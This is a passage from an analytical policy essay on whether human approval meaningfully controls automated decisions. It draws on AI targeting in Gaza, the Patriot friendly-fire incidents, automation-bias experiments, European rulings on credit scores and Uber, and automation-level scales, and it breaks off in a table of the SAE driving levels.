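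The threshold test identifies decisions that the other tests miss. It can't be the only test, because every detector has a threshold, even a smoke alarm, and a low threshold does little harm if people examine each result carefully. The threshold matters most when that examination is weak, because whoever sets it is then effectively deciding who will be attacked. That person should be named in the record.

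### Accuracy and responsibility

Defenders of these systems argue that they make fewer mistakes than tired people with too much to read. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, according to NZ Herald. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Probasco describes the older, manual process as inefficient and prone to error at every stage, from collecting data to matching munitions.

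B. made one of the better arguments for Lavender when he said he trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Revenge and exhaustion distort human judgment, and a program can apply the same criteria to everyone. But its results still depend on the judgment of whoever sets the threshold, and by B.'s account those people were under pressure to find more targets.

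There is little public evidence on Maven's accuracy. In Army tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, though it has improved a great deal since. Airwars, the group that published Shabibi's investigation, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and reported an increase in its headline. But President Trump had loosened the rules for American strikes there earlier in 2017, so Maven may not have caused the increase.

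Deaths can rise even when software makes targeting more accurate. If software halves the share of strikes that are mistaken while an army attacks ten times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold. RUSI concluded in 2024 that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy. An army could instead attack the same number of targets and give its analysts more time for each.

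Commanders also remain legally responsible for strikes whatever software they used, as the United States has argued about autonomous weapons. But a court or inquiry needs evidence of what a commander knew, so that responsibility will be hard to enforce if nobody keeps logs of the scores, settings and files behind an approval.

### What the law already asks of the officer

The ICRC has argued for several years that AI should support people who make decisions about the use of force, not replace their judgment. It wants them to have the time and training to question the software's output, which may mean slowing the process down.

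A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the particular person or object is the right one. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the program gathered the information, the army checked only a sample of several hundred names for reliability, and a general policy treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target. The last step, confirming the target's identity, often failed. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, its publication on Israel's digital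 tools, considers tracking by phone location too inaccurate to inform military decisions at all.

Sari's case for letting autonomous weapons do some of the checking doesn't apply to decision-support software, because the target is known before anyone fires and people can complete all four parts first.

A use prohibition could forbid an attack on any target that software has nominated unless an officer records a reason, based on evidence other than the software's score or summary, to believe that this particular person or building is a lawful target. Maven's maps and weapon comparisons would remain lawful.

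Such a rule would slow targeting, though perhaps by less than armies suggest. Israel's targeting division had hundreds of staff before the war began. At half an hour per name, 200 analysts working ten hours a day could have examined all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in just over nine days.

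## Human approval under automation bias and time pressure

Requiring human approval helps only if the person refuses when the machine is wrong. Some of the best-documented failures involved the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though crews were at the controls both times.

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system for decades, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it. Switching to automatic mode replaces this approval rule with a veto rule, under which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

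### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both men in the plane. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry.

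The inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault the airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and saw little of what else was in the air. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

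The crew shot down the Tornado jet by mistake despite following existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to US Central Command's own investigation (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts this incident among three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements. Hawley leaves it out and counts two in 11.

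After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to put a person back into the decision to fire. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

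This arrangement formally had a human in the loop, but the officer who ordered the launchers readied didn't realise that his order served as the approval. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, because in both cases the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### How the approval lost its meaning

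When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley recounts that the Army then began to trust the mode without question, while reducing its crews' training and experience. He had warned about this in a 1992 paper.

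By 2017, such systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than what Hawley called "having a warm body at the system's control station".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support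 it.

Hawley agrees about control but emphasises expertise more. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that people control such a system only if they can get an adequate picture of the situation and know enough to interpret it. The Army's inquiry had criticised its training for rewarding rote drills over critical thinking. The Army later added a Weapon Safe setting that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

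*Machine Failing* traces the accidents to how the Army bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, didn't get feedback from soldiers until the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. The study argues that more experienced operators probably wouldn't have reduced the risk much. That seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, which a short delay would probably have saved, but the study is right that approvers can't correct a software error when no other information contradicts it.

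### Errors people miss and errors they follow

Psychologists had begun to measure the problem before the war. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the experiment used 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

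Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red for ten seconds. An automated aid announced most events correctly, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

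An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not report it. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18 of them. A commission error means following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

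These students believed the computer made mistakes. They estimated that it gave the right instruction about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Telling officers that their software makes mistakes may therefore do little by itself.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid is worthwhile if all errors are equally bad, but in targeting, one wrongly approved strike can matter more than several missed opportunities.

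An approval rule deals only with commission errors. If the model in the imaginary operations centre omits the children in the courtyard from its summary, nothing on the approval screen prompts the officer to look for them.

Some obvious safeguards did not work well. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone, and training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that holding them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but a regulation can't easily require people to feel accountable.

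### A test in nine countries

Michael Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's revised directive in 2023, and Lauren Kahn studied a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they identified ten planes, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

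People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because the advice would have matched their first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched to the advised answer in nearly half of the rounds where the two differed.

People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at an estimated 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. People who had done well in practice switched less. People followed a well-tested human adviser more than any other, which suggests that some of this deference is not specific to AI.

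People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined shorter time limits with more obscured pictures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason why soldiers would identify planes differently, but Hawley's emphasis on expertise is a reason to doubt that.

Expertise does not remove automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defences, and finds that the bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

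The software in the 1999 experiment is obsolete, but the experiment measured how people behave when an aid is usually right, and someone reviewing a good model's output is still in that situation. The students saw a short instruction, whereas a language model can write a page of reasons. If those reasons cite a particular image or intercepted call, the reviewer can check it. A fluent page that cites no evidence may instead persuade the reviewer that someone has already checked. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

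### What passes through a review

If a share *e* of a program's recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get approved is *e* × (1 − *c*).

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations with *e* at 10 percent, so 100 are wrong. The catch rates are illustrative. In every row, the formal rule requires an officer to approve each target.

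| Review time per target | Share of errors caught (*c*) | Wrong targets approved | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 40 | 4% |
| 1 minute | 30% | 70 | 7% |
| 20 seconds | 5% | 95 | 9.5% |

An army that moves from the top row to the bottom approves more than nine times as many wrong targets without breaking the rule. The last row uses the review time that one Israeli officer reported for Gaza, though outsiders don't know the real catch rate there. The students in Skitka's study caught about 35 percent of the wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. At that rate, reviewers would let 65 of the 100 wrong targets through.

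Better software may not reduce the number of wrong recommendations approved if the army uses it to go faster. Suppose a new model halves *e* to 5 percent, and commanders respond by shortening the five-minute review until *c* falls from 60 to 20 percent. The share of recommendations that are wrong but approved stays at 4 percent. Even with the same review time, *c* may fall as the software improves, because long periods without a visible error make people less watchful, as Hawley observed with Patriot.

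### When oversight makes bad software acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that approval rules can fail and can also do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms in settings such as courts and welfare agencies. Washington State, for instance, allows agencies to make high-impact decisions with facial recognition only if people meaningfully review those decisions.

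He argues that these policies give people a job that most research suggests they can't do reliably. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to adopt software that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Agencies and vendors get to use the software, and when it goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved its output. The proposed reprimand of the Patriot officer fits this pattern, since the inquiry that blamed him also criticised the training he had received.

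Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want to remove people from these decisions or ban algorithms altogether.

Militaries would object that they can't publish how their targeting software performs. Congress's defence committees could review the evidence in secret, which would be weaker than public review but stronger than an assurance that an officer will be present. A harder objection is that people may do worse without the software. The students with an unreliable aid still outscored those without one, and the Patriot crews could not have intercepted ballistic missiles by hand. This is a reason to test the person and the software together, which is close to what Green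 proposes.

### A minimum time to decide

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The paper argues, based partly on a laboratory study of drivers, that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven.

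The Patriot incidents are a poor argument for the proposed minimum. ARI puts the time available in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry puts it at about one minute, 12 times the proposed minimum. The exemption for defensive systems would probably cover Patriot anyway. More time does not guarantee a better decision either. *Machine Failing* recounts that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes had four minutes between an Iranian airliner's appearance on their radar and the decision to shoot it down, but a confusing display apparently contributed to their belief that the plane was descending toward them.

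A delay helps most when new evidence arrives during it. The Tornado's path, for example, was about to change, and the software would have responded. But an officer looking at a still picture of a house learns nothing by waiting five seconds and probably needs many minutes to read the intelligence behind the target. A statutory minimum should therefore depend on the task. If Congress set a single low number, armies might treat it as the proper length of a review, although ARI calls the minimum a precondition, not a guarantee.

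CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, suggests making some decisions earlier. It found that having a human decide whether to fire doesn't eliminate the risk to civilians, because people also misidentify targets under pressure. International forces in Afghanistan had more success in reducing that risk from 2009, when they began to address some critical questions during planning, which left fewer decisions to make under pressure.

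### Evidence that people actually use

Independent evidence helps only if reviewers use it. Students in Skitka's study had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. Requiring officers to open the original video addresses the weak form but may not reduce the strong form.

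An army could require officers to record their own identification before they see the software's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this and still often changed their answers after seeing the software's, but this procedure at least records what each person thought independently. It would take longer and be impractical for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

### Planted errors and override rates

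Planting false targets among the real ones would measure *c* directly. The 1999 experiment did essentially this, with 12 failures among 100 events. An army could run the test in exercises, where nobody can fire on a false target by accident. If officers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, *c* would be about 70 percent, give or take 13 percentage points. Testers could also delete real information from the software's summaries to see whether anyone notices. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, because errors that are easier to spot would make the estimate of *c* too high.

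An override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is much less informative, even when it matches the software's error rate. Two teams could each reject 10 percent of their recommendations when 10 percent are wrong. If one team rejects exactly the wrong ones, it approves no errors. If the other rejects at random, it catches only a tenth of the errors, so 9 percent of all its recommendations are wrong and approved.

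The second team also rejects 90 good recommendations in every 1,000. People sometimes distrust good automated advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least background in AI were less inclined to follow its advice than those with a little more. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. The army may miss an opportunity if a valid target in a town is rejected, but the crew may die if they reject a valid warning of an incoming missile. A test therefore needs correct recommendations as well as planted errors, with separate limits on accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones.

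A use prohibition could build on such tests by forbidding an army to act on software-nominated targets faster than the pace at which its officers had caught a stated share of planted errors. Commanders who wanted a thousand approvals an hour would have to show that their staff could still catch that share of errors at that speed, or assign more people to the work.

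## Credit scoring in Europe: when a score counts as a decision

European courts have had to work out whether a person who signs off on a computer's result has actually made a decision. The cases involve loans and taxi drivers, and they depend on the interpretation of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR gives the example of a website that automatically refuses a loan application.

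Article 22 is a use prohibition with exceptions. Companies may still automate such decisions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

Read literally, the word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk confirm every refusal the software proposes. Two companies can also split the work, with one calculating a score and the other signing off on the decision. The first can then claim that it only supplied information, and the second that a person decided.

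### The SCHUFA judgment

On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the split between two companies in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment after a private German credit agency. It was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

SCHUFA sells predictions of how likely a consumer is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors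 it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was by itself an automated decision.

The CJEU applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
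2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation met this condition. Once the score itself is the decision, it no longer matters whether a bank employee looks at it afterwards.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

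The court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a person's score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with that person.

The court's main reason was the risk of circumvention. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, the agency would escape Article 22 even though the score largely settled the outcome. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't officially made, and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

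The judgment does not ban credit scoring, but an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant paragraph regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The CJEU left that question to the German judges. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the agency as well as the lender.

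The last signature no longer settles who decided. What matters is how much influence the software's output has on the person who signs.

### How much influence is enough

The CJEU did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. It referred both to a score that plays a "determining role" and to a lender that "draws strongly" on it, which may not mean the same thing. A score that makes up 40 percent of a lender's points system might meet the second description but not the first. The CJEU did not have to choose between them, because the Wiesbaden court had already assumed strong reliance in its question.

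The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a score influences decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. It then asks its loan officers to judge a similar group without seeing the scores. They refuse 900 of every 1,000, because the unpaid debts that lowered the scores also appear in the applicants' files. The score accounts for about 50 of the refusals. If the officers had refused only 300, the score would account for about 650. The bank's ordinary records would look the same in both cases.

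A credit agency may not know whether its score counts as a decision. It can sell the same score to a lender that rejects everyone below a fixed number and to another that treats the score as one item among ten. The score counts as a decision for the first lender's applicants but perhaps not for the second's. To find out how lenders use the score, an agency could require them to report their cut-offs and refusal rates. A contract that merely told lenders not to rely too heavily on the score should not protect the agency, since the judgment depends on what lenders do.

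An agency might also try to avoid the rule by selling five partial scores, none of which determines the outcome alone. A court that followed the reasoning about circumvention would probably consider the scores together.

A more basic objection to an influence test is that it restricts good advice more readily than bad. Lenders have good reason to follow an accurate score, and the more they follow it, the more clearly it counts as a decision. They may ignore an inaccurate one, which then remains only information. This is tolerable under the GDPR, which still allows automated decisions under an exception and with safeguards. An absolute ban on automated decisions could push people to disregard reliable software just to stay within the law.

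### Uber's reviewers

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the other loophole, in which an employee confirms what the software proposes. Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output.

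The lower court had accepted this explanation. It found "meaningful human intervention" because both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the law firm De Clercq. The appeal court wanted evidence of what those employees had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber did not show that their checks were much more than symbolic. The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them respond, and it ruled that software alone had decided their cases. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

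An interview is reasonable evidence of review, because the driver can supply facts that the software never had. But a company could add a scripted five-minute call that changes nothing, and an employee who spends an hour with the trip records might review a case properly without speaking to anyone. European regulators' guidelines use a more general standard. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises it, the reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

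The two Amsterdam courts disagreed more about who had to prove that human involvement was "meaningful" than about what the word means. Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever makes a claim to prove it, but the GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that it complied. One question in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) is whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof. If it did, that was sensible, because only Uber had records of what its employees did.

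Those records can be hard to obtain. In the Uber case and two linked cases, one of them against the ride-hailing company Ola, the appeal court held that the right to an explanation of an algorithm applies only to fully automated decisions. A driver may therefore have to show that the human review was a sham before he can get the information that would help him show it. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

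For decisions that did qualify, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the relative weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could not use trade secrecy to withhold everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the drivers' union ADCU reported that Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### When one company does both

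SCHUFA and its customers were separate companies, but a bank could run a general-purpose model on its own servers. The model might summarize each application in a paragraph that ends "likely to miss payments", and a loan officer might read nothing else. Article 22 should be able to cover this, because it applies to automated evaluation of a person whether or not the result is a number.

It is less clear that the SCHUFA reasoning applies when a bank runs its own model. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved in SCHUFA, and such a bank can't claim that another company holds the explanation. But the Amsterdam court had already treated fraud scores that ride-hailing companies calculated for their own use as automated decisions. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority likened AI systems that help prepare decisions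 to credit agencies.

If the SCHUFA reasoning does not apply, the outcome depends on whether the officer genuinely reviewed the decision, as it did in the Uber case. Either way, the bank would be accountable for the decision. A developer who published the model's weights and never handled the applicant's data would be in a very different position from SCHUFA, which calculated OQ's score itself.

### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

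The CJEU returned to the issue of secrecy in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used the personal data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

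In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a French complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

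Uber said it would appeal, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denies ever automating permanent removals and argues that few drivers were affected, citing 126 removals for low ratings across Europe in 2021. The size of the fine gives companies a strong reason to involve people in such decisions, but the case doesn't establish how much those people must do, because the authority found that nobody had been involved.

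### The British wording and the EU's proposed changes

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under these articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers may issue regulations on which cases qualify.

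Britain's new wording puts into statute roughly the approach the Amsterdam appeal court took, so a lender should no longer be able to avoid the rule by having a clerk confirm everything. But the wording addresses the role of the person in the process, whereas the SCHUFA judgment addresses the output that person receives. British courts may take that judgment into account but are not bound by it. Britain also narrowed the general prohibition, which now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Companies may automate most other decisions if they provide safeguards.

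The table shows how each approach would probably treat four ways of handling a loan application.

| How the lender decides | Who signed last? | Is the agency's score a decision (SCHUFA)? | Is the lender's decision solely automated (UK wording)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website rejects everyone below a set score | Nobody, so automated | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk confirms each low-score refusal in seconds | A person, so not automated | Yes | Probably |
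| An officer reads payslips and overturns a third of the low-score refusals | A person, so not automated | Unclear, since the score still settles most cases | No |
| An officer reads only a summary by the bank's own model | A person, so not automated | Does not arise, since there is no agency | Depends on whether the officer could and did question the summary |

The EU may loosen its own rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. One change would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, regards the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention could become a formality, and that companies could refuse, delay or charge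 for requests to see personal data. Limiting these requests would matter as much as loosening the rule on automation, because people like OQ use them to find out how a company judged them.

The member governments' first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), though later drafts could differ. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

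### What a rule between states could borrow

Governments could adopt the idea that an output counts as part of a decision when the people who receive it nearly always follow it. This would support the wide reading of "the decision to use" in the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons. Governments could also follow the Amsterdam court in requiring whoever claims that a human reviewed the output to show what that human did.

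Enforcement would be much harder to copy. OQ knew that a lender had refused her and could complain, but people on a target list usually don't know they are on it. She could also take a public authority to court, whereas no court can compel two nuclear powers to hand over their command software. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling relies on a trusted regulator or judge who can examine secret material, and the American and Chinese governments have nobody in that role. Even with these advantages, OQ waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer.

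The software's influence would also be harder to measure in nuclear decisions. Banks process enough applications to calculate a refusal rate, but no country has a comparable record of nuclear decisions. Governments could create one by running exercises with planted false alarms. If warning staff accepted nearly all of the false alarms, the software would count as making the decision, and the government would have to add an independent check before using it. Software would not fail this test for being reliable, because the test counts only how often staff accept wrong outputs. Each government could run the test itself, but neither could confirm the other's results without access to its exercises.

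## Driving automation levels: a taxonomy used in law

European courts determine after the fact whether software made a decision. A legislature could instead rank systems in advance by how much of a task the machine does, and ban those above a certain rank. Engineers call these ranks levels of automation. Regulators have already used one such scale, the SAE levels for cars, and their experience suggests how a similar ban on AI might work.

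### Ten levels for undersea robots

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later writers usually quote a shortened version:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
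5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts by itself and then informs the person.
8. It acts by itself and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts by itself and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

At Level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, while at Level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes. A treaty that banned weapons at Level 6 and above would therefore require human approval for every strike. But Level 5 sets no minimum time for the approving officer to think. The steps between levels are also uneven. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports after a strike, which is too late to protect the people already hit.

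Researchers developed these scales to compare designs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, tested intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved in a task. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reports that Sheridan later said he had never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation".

### Rating four functions separately

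*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, because a single number can't describe a system that does one of these by itself and leaves another to a person.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with a system that automated much of the analysis but little of the action. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task with this system than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving weapon release to them. The experiment measured how well pilots performed and doesn't establish that they would have refused a wrong target.

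The table gives rough ratings for this arrangement and three weapons or programs from earlier examples.

| System | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation in the flight experiment | High | High | Shared | Low |
| Lavender, by the officers' account | High | High | High | Low |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Low | Low | Low | High |
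| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself | High | High | High | High |

A treaty that mentioned only "high automation" could be read as limiting either automated action or automated decisions. The first reading would ban the homing missile and allow Lavender, while the second would ban Lavender and allow the missile.

### What the SAE levels divide

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, first published its levels for cars in 2014 as standard J3016. They depend on three definitions:

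- The *driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing the destination isn't part of it.
- The *operating conditions* (SAE's term is "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and so on for which the maker designed a feature.
- The *fallback duty* is the duty to take over the driving, or bring the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions.

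| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback duty | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Set conditions |
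| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

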